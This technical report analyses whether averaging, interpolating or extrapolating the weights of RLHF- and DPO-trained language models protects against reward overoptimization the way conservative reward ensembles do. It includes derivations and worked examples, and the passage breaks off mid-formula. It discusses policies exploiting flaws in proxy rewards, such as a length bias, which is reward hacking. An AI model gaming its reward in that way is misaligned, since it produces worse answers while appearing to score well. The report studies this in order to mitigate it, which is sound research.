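# Averaging, merging and extrapolating the weights of preference-trained language models, and whether this works like an ensemble

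## Preference training, overoptimization and reward ensembles

Weight averaging, model merging and weight extrapolation change a trained language model by arithmetic on its parameters, with no further training. A developer can average several checkpoints from one training run, combine the weights of separate runs, move a model back towards the model it started from, or push it beyond the point where training stopped. This report covers models that have gone through preference training, in which people's choices between pairs of answers shape what the model produces. This training maximizes a learned score that contains errors, and optimizing it too hard makes the answers worse. One defence is to learn several scores and distrust answers on which they disagree. The question is whether arithmetic on weights gives the same kind of protection or only changes how far the training has gone.

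### The reference model and the RLHF objective

For a prompt $x$, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response $y$. Preference training begins with a model that has already learned from written demonstrations through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). This SFT model is the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The policy, $\pi$, is the model that preference training then changes, treated as a probability distribution over responses.

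In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a network that outputs one number, $r(x,y)$, for each response $y$ to a prompt $x$. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. This probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change it.

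Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the policy and the reference model assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much the reward must rise to offset each unit of divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy near the distribution on which the reward model is accurate and preserves variety in the responses.

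This objective has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add to one. Substituting this definition turns the objective into $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi=\pi^*$. So the optimum is the reference model with each probability multiplied by an exponential of the reward.

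The exponential makes the result sensitive to $\beta$. If two responses differ in reward by 0.2, the optimum multiplies the odds between them by $e^2$, about 7.4, at $\beta=0.1$, and by $e^4$, about 55, at $\beta=0.05$. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) gives a short proof that the total drift is still bounded. Since $\pi^*$ must do at least as well on the objective as the reference model, whose KL is zero, the KL of $\pi^*$ cannot exceed the gain in average reward divided by $\beta$.

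### DPO and the implicit reward

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model. Solving the formula above for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses, which nobody can compute. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, DPO minimizes

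$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and gives more weight to pairs that the current policy ranks wrongly. The quantity $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent any Bradley–Terry reward up to a term that depends only on the prompt.

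Any change to the weights of a DPO policy also changes its implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, because the policy defines that reward. Every policy is also exactly optimal for its own implicit reward, as substituting the reward into the formula for $\pi^*$ shows. The implicit reward therefore can't show that a DPO policy has gone badly wrong, and detecting the fault requires a score from outside the policy.

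### The overoptimization curve

The score that training maximizes, whether learned or implicit, is a proxy reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a higher proxy reward usually goes with better responses early in training, but that strong optimization tends to move the policy into regions that the training data hardly covered, where superficial correlates of quality dominate the score. Measuring the resulting loss of quality requires a gold reward, a separate score that stands in for true quality and is not used in training.

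Human ratings would be the natural choice, but a scaling study needs a great many of them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and followed the gold reward as the policies drifted. For reinforcement learning the gold reward fitted

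$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

with the reference model's reward set to zero. (Gao and colleagues write $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for $a$ and $b$.) The constants depend on the reward model and its data.

The peak follows from the derivative, $R'(d)=a-b-b\log d$. Setting it to zero gives

$$d^*=\exp\!\left(\frac{a}{b}-1\right),\qquad R(d^*)=b\,d^*,$$

and since $R''(d)=-b/d$ is negative for positive $b$, this is a maximum. Measured from the peak, the curve has the same shape whatever the constants: at $k$ times the peak distance, the gold reward is $k(1-\log k)$ times its peak value. A policy that stops at half the distance keeps about 85% of the possible gain. One that goes to twice the distance keeps 61%. At $e\approx2.72$ times the distance, which is about 7.4 times the KL, the whole gain has gone, and beyond that the policy is worse than the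 reference model. Falling short is cheaper than going too far by the same factor.

The formula is an empirical fit and fails close to the reference model, where it implies an infinite slope. Gao and colleagues tried forms with a finite slope, but these fitted or extrapolated worse, or needed an extra parameter.

In the reinforcement-learning runs, $a$ hardly varied with the size of the reward model, while $b$ fell steadily as the reward model grew. A smaller $b$ moves the peak outwards and, if $d^*$ is above 1, upwards. A real improvement in the reward raises the entire curve in this way. More preference data has a similar but slow effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) covers proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. It uses a simpler optimizer, best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The best attainable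 gold reward grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That form explained 99.2% of the variance and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact law is unsettled, but under either one each further gain takes far more data than the last.

The KL penalty did not have this effect in Gao and colleagues' runs. They varied its strength and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had drifted, not on the penalty's strength. A stronger penalty made the policy settle after less drift, much as stopping the training earlier would have. They warn that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters.

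### The same rise and fall in DPO

DPO might avoid overoptimization because it trains on a fixed set of comparisons and never queries a reward model on new text. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, using DPO and two relatives that replace its logistic loss, IPO and SLiC. IPO pulls the margin between the two responses towards a fixed target, and SLiC stops increasing it once it is large enough. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, on 92,000 comparisons, with seven values of $\beta$ for each combination of method and model size. For the gold reward, they had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset, then plotted the models' win rate against KL.

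With all three methods, win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. Most runs with the loosest constraint reached their best win rate a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data, then declined while KL kept rising. The 1-billion-parameter model showed overoptimization almost at once. IPO held the policy closer to the reference model than DPO did at the same $\beta$, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no decline, so win rate does not always fall within the range a run covers. Gemma2-2b showed similar trends on dialogue data.

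The law for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $d$, the form Gao and colleagues had found for best-of-$n$ sampling, did about as well. The DPO results are much stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than they are for any one formula, so the peak derived above is a guide to the shape of the curve, and its exact value is not very reliable.

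Rafailov and colleagues suggest that overoptimization happens without a separate reward model because the data constrain the policy so little. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, with one person preferring the first to the second and another preferring the second to the first. If the reference model gives those two equal probability, any policy that also gives them equal probability minimizes the DPO loss. That includes a policy that puts half the probability on each, and one that puts nearly all of it on the third response, which nobody has judged. Real datasets cover a tiny part of the space of responses, and in a small simulated decision tree all three methods moved substantial probability onto paths absent from the preference data.

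Training statistics are poor warning signs of overoptimization. Within each model size, how accurately the implicit reward ranked pairs had no discernible relation to the win rate. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) reports a more recent case in software agents, covering 16 DPO configurations, one of which lowered the score on banking tasks to 0.01. The implicit-reward margin could be large even as the probability of correct responses fell, because the margin grows whenever the probability of the rejected response falls faster. The paper gives no KL curve for these runs, so they show that the margin can miss a decline but not what shape the decline takes.

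The curve has less direct confirmation than its reputation suggests. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) replaces the judge with a gold reward model and again fits the curve of Gao and colleagues to summarization win rates against the square root of KL. Its modified DPO did better than the baselines under weak regularization, and at a much lower KL, but that result alone would also be consistent with a policy that merely stopped nearer the peak. By 2026, *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, by Barla, Nevali and colleagues, treats the problem as well known. It adds that validation loss is an unreliable guide to when to stop, which is one reason a low-compute correction after training would be useful.

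### Reward ensembles and their three rules

An explicit ensemble keeps several reward models separate and combines their outputs by a stated rule. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, usually trained five on identical data, with different random seeds for the output layer and the order of the examples. For reward models $r_1,\dots,r_k$ they compared three rules:

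$$r_{\text{mean}}=\frac1k\sum_i r_i,\qquad r_{\text{worst}}=\min_i r_i,\qquad r_{\text{var}}=r_{\text{mean}}-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i\left(r_i-r_{\text{mean}}\right)^2.$$

The second is worst-case optimization. The third, uncertainty-weighted optimization, subtracts a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance among the members.

Suppose all five models give response A a reward of 1, while four of them give response B 0.5 and the fifth gives it 4 because B triggers a flaw in that model.

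| Rule | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Worst case | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 1.0 | 0.22 |

The mean ranks B first. Averaging shrinks the fifth model's error to a fifth of its size, but training can still exploit what remains, and a large enough error will outweigh any number of accurate members. Unlike the mean, the other two rules are conservative, meaning that they lower the value of B because the members disagree about it. In experiments by Coste and colleagues, best-of-$n$ sampling still overoptimized the mean when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, but it did not overoptimize the two conservative rules.

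The worst-case rule also applies to policies. Barla and colleagues train an ensemble of DPO-style policies on separate parts of the data and take the minimum of their implicit rewards. Substituting this minimum into the formula for the optimal RLHF policy makes each response's probability proportional to the lowest probability any member gives it, after a correction that depends on the member and the prompt, so a response keeps its probability only if every member supports it.

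Conservatism has a limit of its own. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split the members' errors into a shared part and a part peculiar to each. If each of $J$ members has error variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between members is $\rho$, the mean has error variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

With five members, this is a fifth of $\sigma^2$ when the errors are uncorrelated and three fifths when $\rho=0.5$, and adding more members never brings it below $\rho\sigma^2$. The shared part of the error doesn't show up as disagreement, because adding the same error to every member's score for a response leaves the differences between members unchanged. If all five reward models have learned from the same comparisons that longer answers are better, they will all give a long, empty answer a similarly high score, and neither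 conservative rule will lower that score for disagreement.

### Raising the curve or moving along it

An operation on the weights of a trained policy can improve its gold reward in two ways. It can raise the overoptimization curve, making the policy better than ordinary training could at the same distance from the reference model, or it can move the policy to another point on the same curve, which is relocation. If a run went to twice the distance at which gold reward peaks and kept 61% of the possible gain, any operation that halves the distance along the same curve brings the gold reward back to its maximum. This is an improvement of more than 60%, but it doesn't correct any errors in the reward, and a lower learning rate or an earlier stop would have had the same effect.

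The table above shows why relocation, which shrinks good and bad shifts in probability alike, cannot replace conservatism, which changes which responses gain. Under the mean rule, the flawed response B scores 0.2 higher than the sound response A, so the optimal policy multiplies the odds of B over A by $\exp(0.2/\beta)$. Raising $\beta$ brings that factor closer to 1 but never below it, so B always gains on A. Under the worst-case rule, the optimal policy instead multiplies the odds of A over B by $\exp(0.5/\beta)$, so A gains more as optimization gets stronger.

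A better score after merging or averaging is consistent with either account. Distinguishing them requires comparing the new policy with the unmodified method across that method's whole range, over several values of $\beta$ and several stopping points. This shows whether the new policy scores above the old curve at equal KL and whether it scores above the old peak. Even a higher curve is not evidence of conservatism, because a larger reward model also raises the curve, and plain averaging may raise it by cancelling independent errors.

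KL is an imperfect basis for comparing policies. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ sampling to reach comparable rewards, and they point out that some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward. If weight arithmetic removes such changes, the policy will look better at equal KL even though its peak gold reward is unchanged. Peak gold reward is therefore better evidence of protection against reward errors than gold reward at equal KL.

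## What changing the weights does to the policy's output

Let $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ be the weights of the reference model and a trained policy. Their difference, $\delta=\theta-\theta_0$, is the task vector, which has one entry for each parameter. Averaging the weights of $M$ policies that started from the same reference model gives $\theta_0+\frac1M\sum_i\delta_i$. Interpolation keeps a fraction $\eta$ of one task vector, giving $\theta_0+\eta\delta$ with $\eta$ between 0 and 1. Extrapolation adds an extra multiple $\alpha$ of the task vector to the trained policy's weights, giving $\theta_0+(1+\alpha)\delta$.

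A neural network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so averaging the weights of two good networks may not produce a good network. If the two were trained separately from scratch, the result is usually very bad.

### Linear mode connectivity

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained pairs of image classifiers that had the same starting weights but saw the training images in different orders and with different random distortions. They then measured the error $E$ at 30 points on the straight line between the two sets of final weights. The error barrier is the highest error on the line minus the average error at its ends:

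$$\max_{0\le t\le 1}E\big((1-t)\theta_1+t\theta_2\big)-\tfrac12\big(E(\theta_1)+E(\theta_2)\big).$$

Two networks are linearly mode connected when this barrier is about zero. Frankle and colleagues allowed up to 2 percentage points for noise.

When the pair started from random weights, the error at the barrier rose to the level of random guessing in every network except the smallest, a digit recognizer. The researchers then trained a single network for a while, copied it, and trained the two copies separately. The barrier disappeared if they made the copies after 3% of training for ResNet-20, a small network, or after 20% for the larger ResNet-50. Late copies have less time to drift apart, but that doesn't explain the result in the smaller networks, where the barrier was the same when the copies trained for the full original length.

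The barrier arises partly because a network's hidden units have no fixed order. Swapping two units, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the function. Two networks trained from scratch may therefore learn similar features in different units, and averaging their weights then blends units that compute unrelated features. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), linear connectivity is common when the networks share the early part of their training, or when researchers reorder one network's units to match the other's before averaging.

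Preference-trained policies are in the first setting, because they share all of pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, tested the effect of a shared pre-trained start on image classifiers. Two networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights had no barrier between them, but two trained from the same random weights did. The fine-tuned pair's weights also finished closer together. On one set of photographs, the distance between them was 193, compared with 815 for the pair trained from random weights. The difference was smaller on chest X-rays, where the distances were 200 and 255.

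The fine-tuned networks also made similar mistakes. The shared starting point that makes averaging possible may also leave fewer independent errors for averaging to cancel, which would weaken its protection against reward errors. However, a low loss barrier between networks is only weak evidence that their errors are similar. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a region of low loss that spans the endpoints of several training runs. Each endpoint was accurate, but only a small number of correct predictions were common to all of them.

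For policies, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, replace error with reward. They call policies connected if, for weights $w_i$ that add to one and for every reward $R_k$,

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i w_i\theta_i\Big)\ge\sum_i w_i R_k(\theta_i).$$

Policies tuned from the language model LLaMA-7B met this condition on summarization and several other text tasks, even though each was trained on a different reward model. This is better evidence here than any result on classifiers, because *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) warns that linear connectivity does not always hold outside computer vision. But the rewards in the condition are the proxy rewards from training, so two badly overoptimized policies can satisfy it. Their average will then have a high proxy reward but may still write poor answers.

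### Averaging weights averages implicit rewards

Connectivity concerns how well a merged policy scores. Predicting which responses it produces requires a stronger assumption. At each step of a response, a language model takes the prompt and the text so far, together written $h$, and computes one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. If the weights have not moved far from $\theta_0$, the logits are approximately linear in the change:

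$$z_\theta(h)\approx z_{\theta_0}(h)+D(h)\,(\theta-\theta_0),$$

where $D(h)$ contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights at $\theta_0$.

Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, make this kind of assumption about policies trained with RLHF. They argue that it is reasonable because fine-tuning moves the weights so little that separately trained policies had weight vectors of equal length pointing in almost exactly the same direction. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023) provide indirect support in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, where they found that when two networks are linearly mode connected, the features in nearly all of their layers are linearly connected too.

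If the logits are linear, averaging the weights averages the logits. A logit equals the logarithm of the token's probability plus a constant that depends only on $h$, so the merged policy's probability for a token $v$ is

$$\bar\pi(v\mid h)=\frac{1}{N(h)}\prod_i\pi_i(v\mid h)^{w_i},\qquad N(h)=\sum_{v'}\prod_i\pi_i(v'\mid h)^{w_i}.$$

This is the normalized geometric mean of the policies. For a response $y$ of a single token, dividing by the reference probability, taking logarithms and multiplying by $\beta$ gives

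$$\beta\log\frac{\bar\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_i w_i\,\beta\log\frac{\pi_i(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\beta\log N(x).$$

The last term is the same for every response to the prompt. So if the runs used the same $\beta$, the merged policy's implicit reward is the average of their implicit rewards, up to a constant that doesn't affect the policy. An explicit ensemble that uses the mean rule combines rewards in the same way.

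Taking the geometric mean of several policies does not penalize responses on which they disagree. The merged policy's implicit reward for a response is the same whether two members assign it rewards of 0 and 2 or both assign 1. The geometric mean can still be much lower than the ordinary average. If two policies give a response probabilities of 90% and 0.1%, the geometric mean is 3% before normalization, while the ordinary average is 45%. This is because averaging the probabilities favours disagreement. For small differences, the logarithm of the average probability is about the average log-probability plus half the variance of the members' log-probabilities, so a disputed response becomes more likely than an undisputed one with the same average reward.

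### Scaling the task vector changes the effective beta

Multiplying the task vector by $c$ covers both interpolation, where $c=\eta$, and extrapolation, where $c=1+\alpha$. With linear logits, and again for a response of one token, the scaled policy is

$$\pi_c(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{c}.$$

If the trained policy is the optimum for a reward $r$ with penalty strength $\beta$, the ratio in brackets is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. Raising it to the power $c$ gives $e^{cr/\beta}$, so the scaled policy is the optimum for the same reward with penalty strength $\beta/c$. Keeping half of the task vector acts like doubling $\beta$, and adding a second copy acts like halving $\beta$. The relation also holds when training is imperfect, because every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, which can replace $r$.

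In *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove this relation for whole responses and test it by mixing the logits of the reference model and the policy as the text is generated. They trained a policy to summarize Reddit posts at $\beta=0.1$, mixed its logits with the reference model's at six values of $c$ from 0.5 to 10, and retrained the policy at the corresponding values of $\beta$, from 0.2 down to 0.01. When another language model, PaLM 2, judged summaries of 1,000 posts, the mixtures and the retrained policies had closely related win rates, even at $c$ above 1. In a simpler task that rewarded only summaries of a certain length, the mixtures also reproduced the retrained policies' distribution of lengths.

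These results support the relation when the logits are mixed directly. Mixing the weights instead requires the further assumption that the logits are linear in the weights. Liu and colleagues report that mixing the weights is feasible but performs worse than mixing the logits. The relation is therefore a better guide to the direction of the change than to its exact size.

It also shows how scaling affects the overoptimization curve. Let $s=\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and let $g$ be the gold reward. Differentiating the formula for $\pi_c$ gives

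$$\frac{d}{dc}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_c\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=c\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_c}(s),\qquad \frac{d}{dc}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_c}[g]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_c}(g,s).$$

The first equation implies that KL rises with $c$. Close to the reference model, KL grows as $c^2$, so its square root, the distance used in the scaling law of Gao and colleagues, is proportional to $c$. Halving the task vector there halves that distance. The second equation implies that the gold reward rises with $c$ as long as implicit reward and gold reward are positively correlated across the responses the policy currently produces. At an interior peak, the two are uncorrelated. Past the peak, further scaling mostly adds probability to responses that the implicit reward overrates.

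If training always reached the exact optimum, interpolating and extrapolating the weights would only produce the same policies as retraining at other values of $\beta$. Real training doesn't reach that optimum, so the policies on the straight line through the weights may be better or worse than those along the path that training took.

### Where the approximation fails

The linear approximation omits curvature. Suppose that, for some logit, the second-order effect of the full task vector is $q$. At scale $c$ the true second-order effect is $c^2q$, but scaling the observed change in the logit predicts $cq$. The true effect therefore exceeds the prediction by $c(c-1)q$, which is $-q/4$ halfway between the two models, $3q/4$ at $\alpha=0.5$ and $2q$ at $\alpha=1$. Interpolation is relatively safe because the error is zero at both ends, whereas in extrapolation the error eventually grows with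 the square of the scale. For averaging, the corresponding error depends on how far apart the policies are in the directions of curvature, so policies that are far from the reference model but close together can still be averaged accurately.

Mixing logits involves no curvature in the weights, yet it can also fail, so curvature isn't the only cause of failure. When Liu and colleagues mixed logits with $c=10$ for the chat model Zephyr-7B, the words began to run together. On a task of rewriting arguments as prose, a PaLM 2 policy at $c=5$ copied the arguments word for word and added stray characters. A very weak effective penalty could produce such text by itself, and so could the way the probabilities are normalized.

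The derivations above treated a response as a single choice. For a longer response, computing the exact geometric mean requires a sum over every possible response, which is infeasible. Liu and colleagues therefore normalize the probabilities at each token, and a merged policy does the same because it generates one token at a time. *DeRaDiff* (2026) similarly applies the mixture at each denoising step in image diffusion models because the exact version is intractable.

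The exact geometric mean of two policies lowers the probability of openings that the policies would continue differently. Normalizing at each token can remove this effect. Suppose both policies begin a response with X or Y, each half the time, and agree on how to continue after Y. After X, one gives 90% to the first of two continuations and 10% to the second, and the other does the reverse. Each of these continuations has a geometric mean of only 30%, so the exact formula lowers the probability of X to 37.5%. With normalization at each token, X stays at 50%.

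It can also change how a scaled policy ranks whole responses. In an example with $\beta=1$, the reference model begins with X or Y equally often. Y is a complete response with reward 0.4. X leads to an excellent ending with reward 3 in 10% of cases and to a poor ending with reward 0 in the rest. Halving the task vector under the exact formula leaves the poor ending with 78% of its reference probability and Y with 95%. Halving it token by token leaves them with 86% and 83%. The poor ending now keeps more of its reference probability than Y does because it begins with X, a token that training made more likely since it sometimes leads to the excellent ending.

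Whether the mixture is arithmetic or geometric also affects the KL. Ramé and colleagues derive, under their linear assumption, that keeping a fraction $\eta$ of the task vector leaves at most that fraction of the KL. They prove this by treating the interpolated policy as an arithmetic mixture of probabilities. Linear logits instead give a geometric mixture, and the bound can then fail for a very sharp policy. If the reference model splits its probability equally between two responses and the trained policy gives one of them 99.9%, the KL is 0.69. Halving the difference in logits still leaves 97% on that response and a KL of 0.56, which is more than half of the original. Near the reference model the bound holds easily, because halving the task vector there cuts the KL to about a quarter.

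### Useful change, shared error and noise

The local approximation makes it possible to follow different parts of a task vector separately. Suppose that several runs start from one reference model, and write the task vector of run $i$ as

$$\delta_i=u+v+\varepsilon_i.$$

Here $u$ is the useful change common to the runs. The shared error $v$, such as a preference for long answers, comes from a reward model or preference data that the runs share. The noise $\varepsilon_i$ is specific to run $i$ and comes from sources such as the order of the prompts and the responses sampled. In the table, the noise is independent across runs and averages to zero.

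| Operation | Useful change $u$ | Shared error $v$ | Noise $\varepsilon_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average $M$ runs | unchanged | unchanged | typical size divided by $\sqrt M$ |
| Interpolate one run | multiplied by $\eta$ | multiplied by $\eta$ | multiplied by $\eta$ |
| Extrapolate one run | multiplied by $1+\alpha$ | multiplied by $1+\alpha$ | multiplied by $1+\alpha$ |
| Average $M$ runs, then extrapolate | multiplied by $1+\alpha$ | multiplied by $1+\alpha$ | typical size multiplied by $(1+\alpha)/\sqrt M$ |

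Only averaging changes the proportions of useful change, shared error and noise, and it does so by reducing the noise. The shared error corresponds to $\rho\sigma^2$ in Afrin and Shihab's formula, the part of an ensemble's error variance that adding members cannot remove. Averaging four runs halves the noise, and doubling the result returns the noise to its original size while making the useful change and the shared error twice as large. In *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe their extrapolation method as amplifying the reward signal that the policy has learned, and warn that it can also amplify spurious features such as a bias towards length.

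Interpolation shrinks all three parts equally, but it can still raise an overoptimized policy's gold reward by moving the policy back towards the point where that reward peaks.

The weights alone don't show how large each part is. Ramé and colleagues found that the task vectors of separate runs were close to orthogonal, although the runs optimized the same reward model and differed only in the order of the prompts. The runs may still have had much in common, including their errors. If most of the length of each task vector is noise, two vectors can be almost orthogonal and still share a short component with a large effect on the output. Averaging nearly orthogonal task vectors produces a shorter one, so an averaged policy also tends to move towards the reference model. Separating $u$ from $v$ is even harder because both are common to all the runs, so it requires a score from outside training.

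### An example with three responses

In this example, a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, to which the reference model gives equal probability. Only A is good, so the gold reward is the probability of A. Each run's implicit rewards use $\beta=1$ and are measured relative to C. Run 1 has learned a large error about B and has rewards of (1, 3, 0), while runs 2 and 3 have rewards of (1, 0, 0). Each response is a single choice, so normalizing per token is the same as normalizing per response.

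| Policy | A | B | C | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0 |
| Run 1 | 11% | 84% | 4% | 0.57 |
| Run 2 or run 3 | 58% | 21% | 21% | 0.12 |
| Average of the three runs | 42% | 42% | 16% | 0.08 |
| Run 1 scaled by 1/3 | 27% | 53% | 20% | 0.09 |
| Worst-case rule over the three runs | 58% | 21% | 21% | 0.12 |

The average has rewards of (1, 1, 0), because averaging shrinks the error on B from 3 to 1. It gives A 42%, compared with 27% for the scaled version of run 1 at almost the same KL. So averaging does more than rescale run 1. No positive scaling of run 1 would give A even the one third it has under the reference model, because A loses probability to B as soon as the policy moves away from the reference.

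Averaging helps partly because it protects against choosing the wrong run. A developer who happened to deploy run 2 would have had 58% on A, and picking one of the three runs at random for each answer would give the same percentages as the average, to the nearest whole number. That match is a coincidence of these rewards, since arithmetic and geometric mixtures generally differ. But a developer with no gold reward doesn't know which run is faulty, and the average avoids the 11% that run 1 would have given.

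The worst-case rule gives rewards of (1, 0, 0), which removes the error on B. The difference from averaging widens as optimization gets stronger. Doubling the rewards raises A's probability to 79% under the worst-case rule, but only to 47% under averaging. Further scaling of the average cannot raise it past 50%, because A and B remain tied.

Unlike averaging, the worst-case rule requires the runs' rewards to have a common zero, which here is the reward of C. Adding a constant to all of one run's rewards changes neither its policy nor the average policy, but it can change which run supplies the minimum. If the rule takes the lowest raw log-ratio $\log(\pi_i/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for each response, without aligning the runs on C, it returns 31% for A, 58% for B and 11% for C, making the bad response the most likely.

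Now suppose all three runs learned the same error from a common reward model, so each has rewards of (1, 3, 0). The average and the minimum are both (1, 3, 0), and both give run 1's policy, which puts 11% of the probability on A and 84% on B.

Scaling one run can't correct the error either, because it leaves B first, A second and C last, as any change of $\beta$ does. For longer responses, token-by-token normalization and curvature can change such a ranking, but neither adds information about which responses are good. Averaging can change a ranking because it brings in rewards from other runs. To the extent that the local approximation holds, it combines these rewards by the mean rule, not by either of the conservative ones.

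## Interpolating a trained policy back towards its reference model

Interpolating a single policy gives the weights $\theta_0+\eta\delta$. It uses nothing from other runs and acts roughly like retraining with a stronger KL penalty, so it is the clearest case of relocation. However, the method was developed for a different problem, the loss of abilities during fine-tuning, and most of the experiments measure how well it restores those abilities.

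### Recovering lost abilities

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) introduced the method, called WiSE-FT, for image classifiers that can recognize categories without any training on the task. Fine-tuning such a classifier makes it more accurate on pictures like those in the training set but less robust on pictures from elsewhere. WiSE-FT interpolates between the original and fine-tuned weights. Accuracy stayed high along the whole line between them, and the interpolated models beat the fine-tuned ones on unfamiliar pictures while still doing well on familiar ones.

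According to *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023), an $\eta$ of about 0.5 usually gives nearly the best results and beats the fine-tuned model on both kinds of picture. This did not hold for the paper's own fine-tuning method, perhaps because that method moved the weights out of the low-loss region around the original model.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, applied the same interpolation to preference training. The "alignment tax" is the loss of earlier abilities during RLHF. They trained OpenLLaMA-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model, first to follow instructions and then to be helpful and harmless. In each round of the second stage, they sampled several responses to every prompt from the current model and fine-tuned it on the response with the highest reward. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and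 French-to-English translation got steadily worse. Performance on common-sense questions improved at first and then declined.

Lin and colleagues compared interpolation with early stopping, penalties on the distance from $\theta_0$, low-rank weight updates, distillation from the reference model and a moving average of the weights. All of these preserved more of the earlier abilities at some cost in reward, and interpolation offered a better trade-off than nearly all the others. It also beat replaying pre-training data during RLHF on two of three benchmarks, even when the replayed data were four times the size of the RLHF data. (That was still only about 0.01% of the pre-training data.)

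These results don't show that interpolation protects against errors in the learned reward. The main experiments use that same reward as one side of the trade-off, so a policy that scores lower on it may be worse or may only have stopped exploiting the reward's flaws.

Lin and colleagues found that interpolating only the lower layers of the network raised both the reward and the benchmark scores. They suggest that different tasks share low-level features, such as representations of words, so averaging these layers gives every task more varied features. They then divided the network into parts and searched for a separate $\eta$ for each part. This changes the proportions within the task vector and can reach policies that no single $\eta$ can. But the search maximizes the learned reward, so there is no particular reason to expect it to remove that reward's errors.

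### Mixing outputs and mixing weights

A developer can also leave both sets of weights alone and interpolate the outputs. This is the logit mixing with which Liu and colleagues tested the relation between scaling and $\beta$, and they call it decoding-time realignment. To produce each token, the program samples from the softmax of

$$(1-\eta)\,z_{\text{ref}}+\eta\,z,$$

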